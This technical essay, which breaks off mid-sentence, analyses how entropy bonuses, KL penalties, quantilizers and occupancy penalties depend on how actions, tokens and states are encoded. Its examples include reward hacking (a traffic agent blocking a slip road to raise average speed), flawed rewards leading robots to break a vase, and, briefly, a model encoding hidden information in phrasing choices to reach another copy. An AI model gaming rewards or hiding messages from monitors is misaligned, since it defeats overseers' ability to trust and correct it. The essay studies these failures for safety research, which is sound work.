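*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that entropy can also lead an agent into danger, because acting safely sometimes requires precision. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between two states and then picks a number from −1 to 1. In the good state, the reward is 1 for numbers within 0.1 of zero and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the good state is worth 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61,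 and the bad state is worth −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. Soft actor-critic learned to choose the bad state, while an algorithm without the entropy bonus learned to choose the good one. The paper reports a similar contrast in a realistic simulation of a quadrotor drone.

This result also depends on the encoding. The safe numbers fill 10% of the range. With a control that adjusts more finely near the centre, the same physical actions could fill 14% of the range. The good state would then be worth −0.27 and become the better choice, even though the danger is unchanged.

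Random behaviour is not a safer fallback unless someone has checked the list of actions it draws from. In the original model of the vase room, a robot acting at random goes round the vase with probability 1/2 and then leaves it alone with probability 1/2, so the vase survives two moves one time in four. In the chosen split with seven patterns, the list contains seven ways to break the vase for each way to spare it, so the vase survives two moves only one time in 64.

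## KL penalties and quantilizers

Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty lets the designer choose the policy that the agent should stay close to. The agent maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖ρ),

where π is the agent's policy, r is the reward, ρ is the reference policy and β sets the price of departing from it, in reward per nat.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe this penalty as current practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, although they prefer to compare the states that the two policies visit. The reward in this setting is a model learned from people's judgements, which tends to be roughly right about behaviour like the reference policy's but can be badly wrong about other behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the danger in an exact model with five possible outputs. Optimising a flawed reward first raised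 the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but further optimisation lowered it to 0.40.

### The optimal policy

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference by an exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/ρ(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

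β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similar proof without calculus and traces to control theory work from 2005 and 2007 a result that researchers training language models later rediscovered. When the agent makes many decisions, the same formula holds in each state, with r(a) replaced by the value of taking action a and then continuing optimally under the penalty.

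At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.23 in reward makes up for an action being ten times rarer under the reference. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator has three outputs, with reference probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed reward is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. At β = 0.05, the formula gives the worst output a probability of only 5%, and average quality rises from 0.74 under the reference to 0.86. If the reference were uniform over the three outputs, the worst one would have a probability of 58% and average quality would be 0.60. The protection comes from the reference's low probability for the third output, so a re-encoding that loses this information removes it.

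### Relabelling and changes of coordinates

A policy is carried along if it gives each physical behaviour the same probability after the re-encoding as before. When the agent's policy and the reference policy are both carried along, relabelling the actions only reorders the terms of the sum in the KL divergence, so its value stays the same.

For a continuous action, a smooth change of coordinates y = g(a) divides both densities by the same factor |g′(a)|, so

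ln [ (π(a)/|g′(a)|) / (ρ(a)/|g′(a)|) ] = ln [ π(a)/ρ(a) ].

Reparametrizing leaves the log-ratio unchanged at every point, so its average under π is unchanged too. The stretching factor that changed the entropy cancels in the ratio, even when g is nonlinear. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) works this out for the tanh squashing that soft actor-critic also uses. *FERPO* (2026) uses the same cancellation to undo the squashing before comparing two policies.

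The cancellation fails if the engineer writes down a new reference in the new coordinates. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as one reference for a robot's internal commands. Those commands have no physical unit, but if the same reference is used for a steering angle, the penalty depends on the unit. Suppose a car's steering policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Its divergence from the reference is 10.4 nats if the angle is measured in degrees and 1.94 nats if it is measured in radians. Minimizing the penalty would narrow the policy's standard deviation to 1 degree in the first case and widen it to 57 degrees in the second.

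Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a common implementation in effect penalises KL(ρ‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖ρ). This leads to a different optimal policy, but the reversed divergence is invariant under the same changes of coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels in either order.

### The chain rule for split actions

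Suppose a modeller splits each action b into copies and writes (b, j) for the j-th copy. A policy's probability for a copy is its probability for b times the share it gives to that copy, π(b) π(j|b), and the same goes for the reference. The logarithm of the ratio then separates into two parts:

ln [ π(b,j)/ρ(b,j) ] = ln [ π(b)/ρ(b) ] + ln [ π(j|b)/ρ(j|b) ].

Averaging under π gives the chain rule:

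KL on the fine list = KL on the coarse list + Σ π(b) KL( π(·|b) ‖ ρ(·|b) ).

The last term is the expected divergence among the copies. It is never negative, so merging actions never raises the KL divergence, which is a case of the data-processing inequality. The two lists give equal divergences only if the policy splits the probability of each action it uses among that action's copies in the same proportions as the reference does.

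Merging actions can therefore hide a departure from the reference, but it cannot create one. If a car's action list treats gentle braking and slamming on the brakes as a single action, a policy can switch entirely from one to the other without penalty. Splitting actions, by contrast, can make the penalty count a departure that makes no real difference.

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* applies this decomposition to robots in which a high-level controller issues commands and a low-level controller turns them into joint movements. The KL divergence between two such robots' movements is at most the divergence between their commands plus the expected divergence between their low-level controllers. It can be smaller than this sum because different commands can produce the same movement. When the agent and the reference share a low-level controller, the second term is zero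 and the penalty depends only on how their commands differ.

### Ten ways to break a vase

In the original vase model, a uniform reference assigns probability 1/2 each to going round the vase and going through it, so a policy that always does either one has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The chosen split with k = 10 has one way to go round and ten ways to break the vase.

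| Reference at the first move | Always go round | Always break, spread evenly over the copies | Always break, using one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50, original list | 0.69 | 0.69 | not applicable |
| Rebuilt as uniform over 11 entries | 2.40 | 0.095 | 2.40 |
| 50/50 carried along, 5% per copy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

A rebuilt uniform reference assigns probability 10/11 to breaking the vase, so a robot that always breaks it receives a small KL penalty, while a careful robot receives one 25 times as large. If the 50/50 reference is carried over instead, the penalties are the same as in the original model, provided that the robot spreads its choices evenly over the copies. Using a single copy adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the penalty by the chain rule.

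The difference is large enough to reverse the robot's behaviour even if it trains on the true reward. Let β be 1, and let the reference be 50/50 in both S and I. State B is worth 0, since the robot can follow the reference there at no cost. The value V of state I under the penalty therefore satisfies

V = 1 + ln( ½ exp(0.9V) + ½ ),

which gives V = 3.49. The odds of going round are exp(0.9V) to 1, so the robot goes round 96% of the time. With the reference rebuilt as uniform over the longer list, the weights ½ and ½ become 1/11 and 10/11. V falls to 1.15, and the robot goes round only 22% of the time. If the engineer carries the 50/50 reference along instead, the figure is 96% again.

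This last result holds for any split in which the copies of an action earn the same reward and lead to equally valuable states. The optimal policy gives copy j a probability proportional to ρ(b) ρ(j|b) exp(r(b)/β). Summing over the copies gives ρ(b) exp(r(b)/β), the same weight the action has on the coarse list. It doesn't matter how the engineer divides the reference's probability among the copies, because the optimal policy divides its own in the same proportions and incurs no extra KL penalty.

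A trained policy may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a policy is too limited to match the ideal distribution, a small β makes it collapse onto ever fewer of the acceptable outputs. Suppose the robot can only learn to pick one entry from the list. Even with the reference carried along, its penalty is then 2.30β larger for breaking the vase, so it goes through only if the reward for doing so is at least that much higher. The distortion happens to protect the vase here, but if the list instead had ten ways to go round and one way to go through, the extra penalty would fall on the safe choice. This extra penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. For a continuous action, any policy that always makes the same choice has an infinite divergence from the reference.

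### Splitting states and time steps

Splitting a state or adding an action logger leaves the KL penalty unchanged if the policy and the reference both ignore the added detail. But engineers often train the reference too, and what it learns can depend on which details the state includes.

In one experiment in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. A reference policy that received only information about the robot's body learned to wander. When it also received the box's position, it learned to move the box around, and when it received the targets' positions instead, it learned to walk towards them. The agent learned fastest with the reference that received the box's position. The experiment changed which task-relevant information the reference received, not just how that information was encoded, but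 a reference trained on irrelevant details could similarly pick up habits that depend on them.

Finer time steps raise a similar problem. Suppose a reference driver chooses left or right with equal probability once a second and holds that choice. Going left for a second incurs a KL penalty of 0.69 nats. If an engineer divides the second into ten steps and makes the reference choose afresh at each one, the penalty for going left throughout is 6.93 nats. To keep the reference driver's behavior the same, the engineer has to make it repeat its first choice for the other nine steps.

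### Rewards that differ among the copies

A learned reward may not give equal scores to copies that are equally good. In that case, the optimal policy treats the whole group as if it had the reward

β ln Σ ρ(j|b) exp(r(b,j)/β),

where the sum runs over the copies j of action b. This is at least as high as the average reward of the copies, and it is higher whenever their rewards differ. If two equally likely copies have errors of +0.2 and −0.2, the errors cancel on average, but at β = 0.1 the group still gains 0.13. Splitting an action therefore makes it more attractive when the reward is noisy, even with a reference that the engineer has carried along correctly.

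The effect is stronger when one copy has a higher reward than the others. Suppose the learned reward gives 1 to one of the ten ways to break the vase and 0 to everything else, including going round. Considering only the first move, with a 50/50 reference and β = 0.1, the ten copies together act like a single action with a reward of 0.77, and the robot breaks the vase more than 99.9% of the time. If the modeller merged the copies and gave the merged action their average reward of 0.1, the robot would break it 73% of the time.

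Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with these resets have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.1 would raise the gain in the two-copy example from 0.13 to 0.19. In the paper's experiments, however, resets led to a much higher true reward than lowering β did, so the formula for the optimum doesn't fully predict what training produces.

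### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also stays close to a trusted policy, but it caps how much more likely each action can become. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a utility function, which may be flawed, and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The quantilizer then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability each contributed.

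With D for the base distribution and Q for the quantilizer's, every action satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. Multiply both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and add up over the actions. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times the base's. Nobody has to know what the cost is. Any policy that satisfies this bound for every possible cost must also respect the cap on every action, because otherwise a cost that fell only on the offending action would break the bound. The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all the policies that respect the cap.

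The cap also limits the KL divergence from the base to ln(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. A limit on KL does not imply a similar cap. If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions and a policy causes it once in a hundred, the policy's expected harm is 10,000 times higher, but its KL divergence from the base can be as low as 0.08 nats.

If the designer divides an action's base probability among its copies, the cost bound still holds however the action is split. The caps on the copies add up to the cap on the original action, so the group's total probability is at most D(b)/q. This is true even if the utility function ranks the copies differently, which caused the problem for the KL penalty. Suppose a trusted policy breaks the vase 1% of the time, split evenly among the ten copies, and one copy again has a mistaken reward of 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the robot breaks the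 vase 96% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer can break it at most 10% of the time, and here does so about 2% of the time. Setting β = 0.1 is not equivalent to setting q = 0.1, but the quantilizer's limit holds however large the error in the reward is.

### A uniform base distribution

If someone redefines the base distribution as uniform over the longer list, it breaks the vase with probability 10/11. With a cost of 1 for a broken vase, the bound on expected cost for q = 0.1 is then about 9.1, which is uninformative because the expected cost cannot exceed 1. If the utility function favours going through, the 0.1-quantilizer breaks the vase every time.

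A correct utility function may not help. Suppose it ranks going round first and q is 1/2. With the original list and a 50/50 base distribution, the quantilizer always goes round. On the longer list, going round has a base probability of only 1/11, so the rest of the top half of the distribution consists of ways to break the vase, and the quantilizer breaks it 82% of the time.

Safety theory often uses uniform distributions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over the listed outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) limits an agent's capabilities by keeping its choice of policy close to a uniform distribution over the policies that do best without information from the reward. Listing one of those policies twice would double its weight.

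*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes this problem for actions. In one example, a single action leads to a good state, and many others lead to a state where a fault makes the observed reward too high. Agents that randomise over actions nearly always end up in the faulty state. The paper's quantilizer picks uniformly among states with a high observed reward, so it goes to each of the two states half the time. The paper warns against sampling from high-reward policies when an agent can't stay in one state, because those policies may all get their reward from the same faulty state.

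Sampling from states removes the dependence on duplicate actions, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how the modeller lists the states. If 100 states have a high observed reward and one of them is faulty, the agent picks the faulty state 1% of the time. If the modeller splits that state into 100 versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, the agent picks one of them about 50% of the time. The split also weakens the paper's guarantee, which limits the agent's long-run loss of true reward to 1 − (1 − √f)², where f is the largest fraction of states that could be faulty. With one faulty state in 1,000, the limit is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and splitting that state into 100 versions raises it to 0.51.

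Dividing a plan into finer time steps weakens a quantilizer's guarantee if q stays the same at each step, even if the designer converts the base distribution to match. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 once to a whole plan has an expected cost of at most ten times the base distribution's. If it applies q = 0.1 separately at each of ten steps, the factors of ten multiply and the bound rises to ten billion times the base distribution's. To keep the original bound, q would have to be about 0.79 at each step. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

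A base distribution estimated from recorded demonstrations is easier to transfer to a new encoding, since an engineer can convert the recordings. Carey built quantilizers from such distributions for three simulated tasks. In all three, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than agents that maximised a flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated robot has to hop forwards, and only at q = 0.01.

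The guarantee also does not cover one step in the Hopper program. A network predicted whether the demonstrator would move each joint by −1, 0 or 1, and the robot then moved the joint by the average of the predicted movements. If the demonstrators moved a joint by −1 half the time and by 1 the other half, the robot would keep it still, which no demonstrator ever did. The base gives that action a probability of zero, so the cap of 1/q times the base probability no longer holds. The average also depends on the coordinates, because averaging movements after a nonlinear change of scale generally gives a different movement.

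## Tokens, strings and meanings in language-model KL penalties

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, and the program running it draws one and adds it to the text. An engineer who wants to keep a trained model close to a reference model can compare their replies as token sequences, as strings of characters or as meanings. Several token sequences can spell the same string, and many strings can have the same meaning. Merging outcomes never raises KL divergence, so the divergence between the two models falls or stays the same when the engineer compares strings instead of token sequences, and again when the engineer compares meanings instead of strings.

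### Cutting the same text in different places

A model's probability for a whole reply y is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [ π(y)/ρ(y) ] = Σ ln [ π(yₜ|past) / ρ(yₜ|past) ],

where yₜ is the t-th token and "past" stands for the tokens before it. Averaged over replies from the trained model π, each term becomes the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This gives the identity that Tang and Munos state for language models:

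KL(π‖ρ) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|past) ‖ ρ(·|past) ) ].

The left side depends only on the probabilities of whole replies. The sum on the right is therefore the same wherever the tokenizer cuts the text, as long as each reply has one token sequence in each vocabulary and each model's probabilities for whole replies stay the same.

Suppose a model is asked whether a mushroom is safe to eat and outputs one of three words. The reference model outputs "safe" 50% of the time, and "unsafe" and "unclear" 25% of the time each. The trained model outputs "unsafe" 60% of the time and the other two words 20% each. In a whole-word vocabulary, every answer is one token. In a split vocabulary, "safe" is still one token, but "unsafe" is "un" followed by "safe", and "unclear" is "un" followed by "clear".

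With whole words, the divergence is 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 2.4 + 0.2 ln 0.8, or 0.2974 nats. In the split vocabulary, the trained model starts with "un" 80% of the time and the reference 50%, which contributes 0.1927 nats. After "un", the trained model continues with "safe" 75% of the time and the reference 50%. Averaged over all answers, this adds 0.1047 nats, for the same total of 0.2974. Two common modifications of the sum make the two totals differ.

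| Quantity (nats) | Whole-word vocabulary | Split vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Average over each answer's tokens | 0.297 | 0.168 |
| Sum, with each vocabulary entry's contribution capped at 0.2 | −0.028 | 0.038 |

The average falls because the split vocabulary divides the divergence of most answers by two. With whole words, the cap makes the penalty negative, so it becomes a small reward for departing from the reference. This happens because the cap cuts the contribution of "unsafe" from 0.53 to 0.2 but does not change the negative contributions of the other words.

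Engineers use both modifications. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match a copy of itself that could see the solution to each problem. They averaged the divergence over tokens and capped each vocabulary entry's contribution, because a few stylistic tokens diverged far more than the mathematical ones and dominated training. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) reports that such a cap also changes the direction in which the divergence corrects the model.

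### Averages over tokens

The argument for averaging the KL penalty over tokens is that replies differ in length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) argues that summing the penalty makes its effective strength β times the number of tokens, which can favour short replies. But at the exact optimum of a summed penalty, two replies with equal reward have the same relative odds as under the reference model, whatever their lengths. A preference for short replies can still arise if the network can't match the reference and so diverges from it somewhat at every token.

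Averaging over tokens can introduce its own length preference. Suppose an engineer divides the log-ratio of each whole answer by its number of tokens and subtracts the result from the reward. If there is no other reward, the best policy with whole-word tokens is the reference itself, which starts its answer with "un" 50% of the time. With the split vocabulary, the best policy does so 65% of the time. It says "safe" less often than the reference does, so the log-ratio for "safe" is negative and raises the reward in full, while the penalty for saying the two-token words more often is halved.

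GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, avoids this distortion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives its objective, which averages both the reward term and the KL penalty over the reply's tokens, so the balance between them within a reply stays the same. But if the tokenizer splits a reply into twice as many tokens, each token gets half the weight in each update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that long incorrect replies therefore receive a smaller penalty per token than short incorrect ones. The same would apply to replies in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens.

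Dividing by a fixed constant removes this bias. *ENIGMA* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that divides by the maximum reply length and has the KL penalty switched off by default. The constant is a number of tokens, so an engineer who changes the vocabulary has to convert it, but only once. To compare models with different tokenizers, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) divides the divergence by the average length of the texts in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. For texts averaging 972 bytes, a divergence of 1,000 nats is 1.03 nats per byte.

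### Gradients that count only the current token

Training code cannot sum over every possible reply, so it estimates the divergence from sampled ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators, K1 and K3. If w is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's, K1 is −ln w and K3 is w − 1 − ln w. Summed over a reply's tokens, both give the correct divergence on average, in either vocabulary.

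But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a correct value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Choosing a token affects the divergence at that position and determines which later positions the model reaches. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the full gradient counts the token's own log-ratio and all later ones for each token, while a token-level gradient counts only the token's own.

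In the mushroom example, suppose "unsafe" earns a reward of 1, the other answers earn 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal model answers "unsafe" 71% of the time in either vocabulary. Training with a gradient that counts only the current token's divergence still gives 71% for whole words, but 75% in the split vocabulary, because the gradient for "un" omits the divergence that follows it. Other things being equal, this omission multiplies a token's odds by the exponential of the divergence that follows it. A token that leads to 3 nats more divergence than its alternative therefore has odds about 20 times too high. The penalty then does little to discourage openings that lead to text where the trained model departs far from the reference.

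Shah and colleagues show that adding K1 to the reward gives the full gradient. Differentiating K1 directly gives a gradient that averages zero, so it does nothing to keep the model close to the reference. GRPO differentiates K3, which for a single token gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(ρ‖π). Tang and Munos point out that for longer replies, the result isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole sequences. The reversed divergence would need text sampled from the reference, but the code samples from the trained model.

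Experimental results are mixed on how much this matters. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Putting K1 in the reward kept training stable and gave better results on both mathematics and science questions, while putting K3 there made training collapse. Tang and Munos found little difference between estimators when the trained model stayed near the reference, but the full gradient reduced the divergence faster when they trained a small model to imitate a much larger one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports no measurable gain from the full gradient, and Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level gradient for long chains of reasoning.

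Noise probably explains part of this. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, note that ignoring the effect on later tokens biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy, and the reduction in noise should matter more for long replies. Zhang and Ba also use a moving average of the model's own past weights as the reference, which probably keeps the divergence, and therefore the distortion, small.

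### One string, many tokenizations

If a vocabulary contains "unsafe", "un" and "safe", the string "unsafe" can be written as one token or two. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) calls any token sequence that decodes to a string a tokenization of that string. The tokenizer's encoder produces the canonical tokenization, and models train on text in this form, but they can generate other tokenizations. In one example, the same model produced the same German sentence once with 26 tokens and once with 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. For German output, the share of non-canonical replies from two open models ranged from 5% to 29% across four tasks.

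If two distributions give positive probability only to canonical tokenizations, each string corresponds to exactly one token sequence, so their token-level and string-level divergences are equal. Chatzi and colleagues prove this for the distribution of training text and a model restricted to canonical output. They also explain why the equality can fail for an unrestricted model, which may give positive probability to several tokenizations of one string. By the chain rule, the token-level divergence exceeds the string-level divergence by the expected divergence between the two models' distributions over tokenizations of the same string. For example, suppose both models always output "unsafe". If the reference writes it as one token 99% of the time and the trained model does so only half the time, the token-level divergence is 1.61 nats.

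Summing the probabilities of all tokenizations is impractical for long strings, because the number of tokenizations grows exponentially with string length. Restricting both models to canonical tokenizations takes much less computation. At each step, Chatzi and colleagues' method excludes tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical. The method slightly lowered quality in some tasks. For example, one model's translation score fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

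The extra token-level divergence may still be informative, because a model's output depends on its own earlier tokens. When another model in the same study tokenized a word in a non-canonical way, it tokenized all later occurrences the same way 88% of the time. Retokenizing a string doesn't change the true reward if that reward depends only on the text, but it may still change the network's behaviour.

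Ghosh and Jyothi measured such changes in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). They call a model tokenization-invariant if it gives approximately the same output for any two tokenizations of the same string. This is a requirement on the model rather than on a metric. They tested three models in 27 languages on six tasks, covering mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. For each question, they retokenized the prompt either at random or into single characters, without changing the text.

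| Model | Relative drop in score, random cuts | Relative drop in score, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Earlier work had found models largely robust to retokenized English text. Retokenized prompts are longer, but that doesn't fully explain the drops in accuracy in other languages. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only retokenized versions up to 5% longer than the canonical one, accuracy on a science test fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. Random retokenization is much more drastic than the occasional odd split in a model's own writing, so these figures probably overstate how much such a split reduces accuracy. They still suggest that keeping a model near its usual tokenizations has some value.

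Fine-tuning on many tokenizations of the same English questions raised Qwen's accuracy across languages, from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly tokenized ones. The relative drop from canonical to random tokenization hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the training improved accuracy without making the model more invariant to tokenization.

### Paying for phrasing

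A database query can have the same effect whether a model writes it as a JSON object or as a function call. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study agents whose output a program decodes and carries out. They define the probability of an action as the total probability of all outputs that the program decodes into it. The KL divergence between two models' action probabilities is a meaning-level KL.

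If all wordings of an action earn the same reward and have the same consequences, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's mix of wordings, as it does for the copies of a split action. Sequence-level and meaning-level penalties then lead to the same actions. Mu and colleagues point out that this fails if the reward depends on the tokens themselves or if the discount depends on the length of the output.

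A trained model may instead settle on one phrasing. Suppose a reply has 20 sentences and the reference spreads its probability evenly over five equivalent versions of each. A model that always uses the same version of every sentence has a divergence of 20 ln 5, or about 32 nats, even though the meaning of the reply is unchanged. If the designer stops training when the divergence reaches 10 nats, the model can reach that limit just by always using the same version of about six sentences.

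Sometimes the designer wants the penalty to apply to phrasing as well as meaning. Shah and colleagues list language drift among the problems that KL penalties are meant to prevent, and a model that drifts into odd phrasing may be hard for people to read, even if a grader accepts its answers. A model could also use its choice among equivalent phrasings to pass information to another copy of itself. A penalty on meaning alone would not discourage either change. Keeping the reference model's style is therefore a reasonable goal where people or monitoring software have to read the output.

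In other cases, the penalty on wording only reduces the room for useful changes. If a designer needs every reply in JSON and the reference uses that format 1% of the time, the change of format alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence. A limit of 5 nats then leaves only 0.4 for improving the answers. It would be better to make the reference use JSON too, or to penalize changes in wording less than changes in meaning, which the chain rule makes possible. Wasserstein penalties are smaller when a token is replaced with a similar one, so they can also reduce the penalty for rewording.

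A meaning-level penalty requires someone to decide which outputs are equivalent. Mu and colleagues count two outputs as the same action only if the program executes the same operation. Ordinary prose has no such test. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses language models to judge whether two answers to a question are the same, and compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group. This assumes that two answers equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other, but small differences can add up to a different meaning. If a group mixed a correct dose of a medicine with a dangerous one, the trained model could switch between them without penalty.

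The reference's distribution over meanings can also change with how the engineer presents the task. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in a trained web agent's input, leaving their contents and the optimal decisions unchanged. The agent's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A reference model may be just as sensitive, so running it on the new layout could produce a different reference policy. Mu and colleagues avoided this by carrying the reference's action probabilities over to the new layout.

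## Divergence between the states two policies visit

A penalty on action probabilities compares what two policies do in each state, but most harm depends on which states they reach. An occupancy measure records this. It gives the share of an agent's time that goes to each pair of a state and an action, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Here γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over time steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Adding the shares of all the actions in a state gives a state-only occupancy measure. In the vase room, with γ = 0.9, a robot that goes round and then leaves the vase alone spends 0.1 of its discounted time in S and 0.9 in I. Its average reward is therefore 0.9, which is the value of S multiplied by 1 − γ. This relation holds for every policy and every reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure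 are equally good whatever the true reward is.

### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw and colleagues show that two policies can take similar actions but visit very different states. In their example, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the written reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the written reward gave doses only slightly lower than the reference policy's, but the effect of the lower doses accumulated, and the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

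The vase room can reproduce this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a clumsy robot in I knocks the vase over with probability 1% at each step. The robot spends 50% of its discounted time with the vase intact. Raising the probability to 2% lowers the share to 34%, although the KL divergence between the two policies in I is 0.004 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar four-state model to prove that penalising the average divergence between action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. For almost any penalty formula, there is a case where the agent improves on the penalised objective but does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The proof relies on averaging over time, because doubling the probability of a rare action adds almost no divergence per step when the discount factor is close to 1. If the divergence is instead summed over the robot's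 discounted steps, it is 0.13 nats and rises towards 0.20 as the discount factor approaches 1.

The KL divergence between two occupancy measures is never larger than this discounted sum. A visit to a state is one part of the history that led there, and dropping the rest of the history cannot increase the divergence. For the clumsy robot, the occupancy divergence is about 0.06 nats. A summed action penalty is therefore at least as strict as a penalty on the occupancy divergence. But it also penalizes differences that don't affect which states the agent visits, and a coefficient large enough to prevent harmful changes may also prevent useful ones.

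### A bound on the true reward

The case for occupancy penalties rests on a theorem about correlated proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues call a written reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But an agent trained to maximise average speed stopped its car on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could flow freely, and the cars behind it never arrived. This is reward hacking by their definition because the agent earned less true reward than the reference policy.

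The theorem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If μ is the agent's occupancy measure and ν the reference's, it is

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(s,a)² / ν(s,a) − 1.

Let G be the agent's gain in true reward over the reference and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. If the agent never visits a pair that the reference never visits, then

G ≥ (1/r) [ G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

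To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference distribution ν. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from ν to μ changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under ν times √χ². So G̃ − rG is at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If a re-encoding raises the divergence to 3, the bound drops to −0.05, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss. Adding a detail that both rewards ignore doesn't change their correlation, so this kind of re-encoding affects the bound only through the divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a sharper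 bound, the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. This bound also depends on the encoding, and falls from 0.50 to −0.05 in the same example.

One way to use the theorem is to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²). The reference has a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the reference, but it may not do better. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy does better than the reference on both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

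### Estimating the divergence

In a large environment, nobody can list the whole occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the reference's. Its output d(s,a) is trained to minimise

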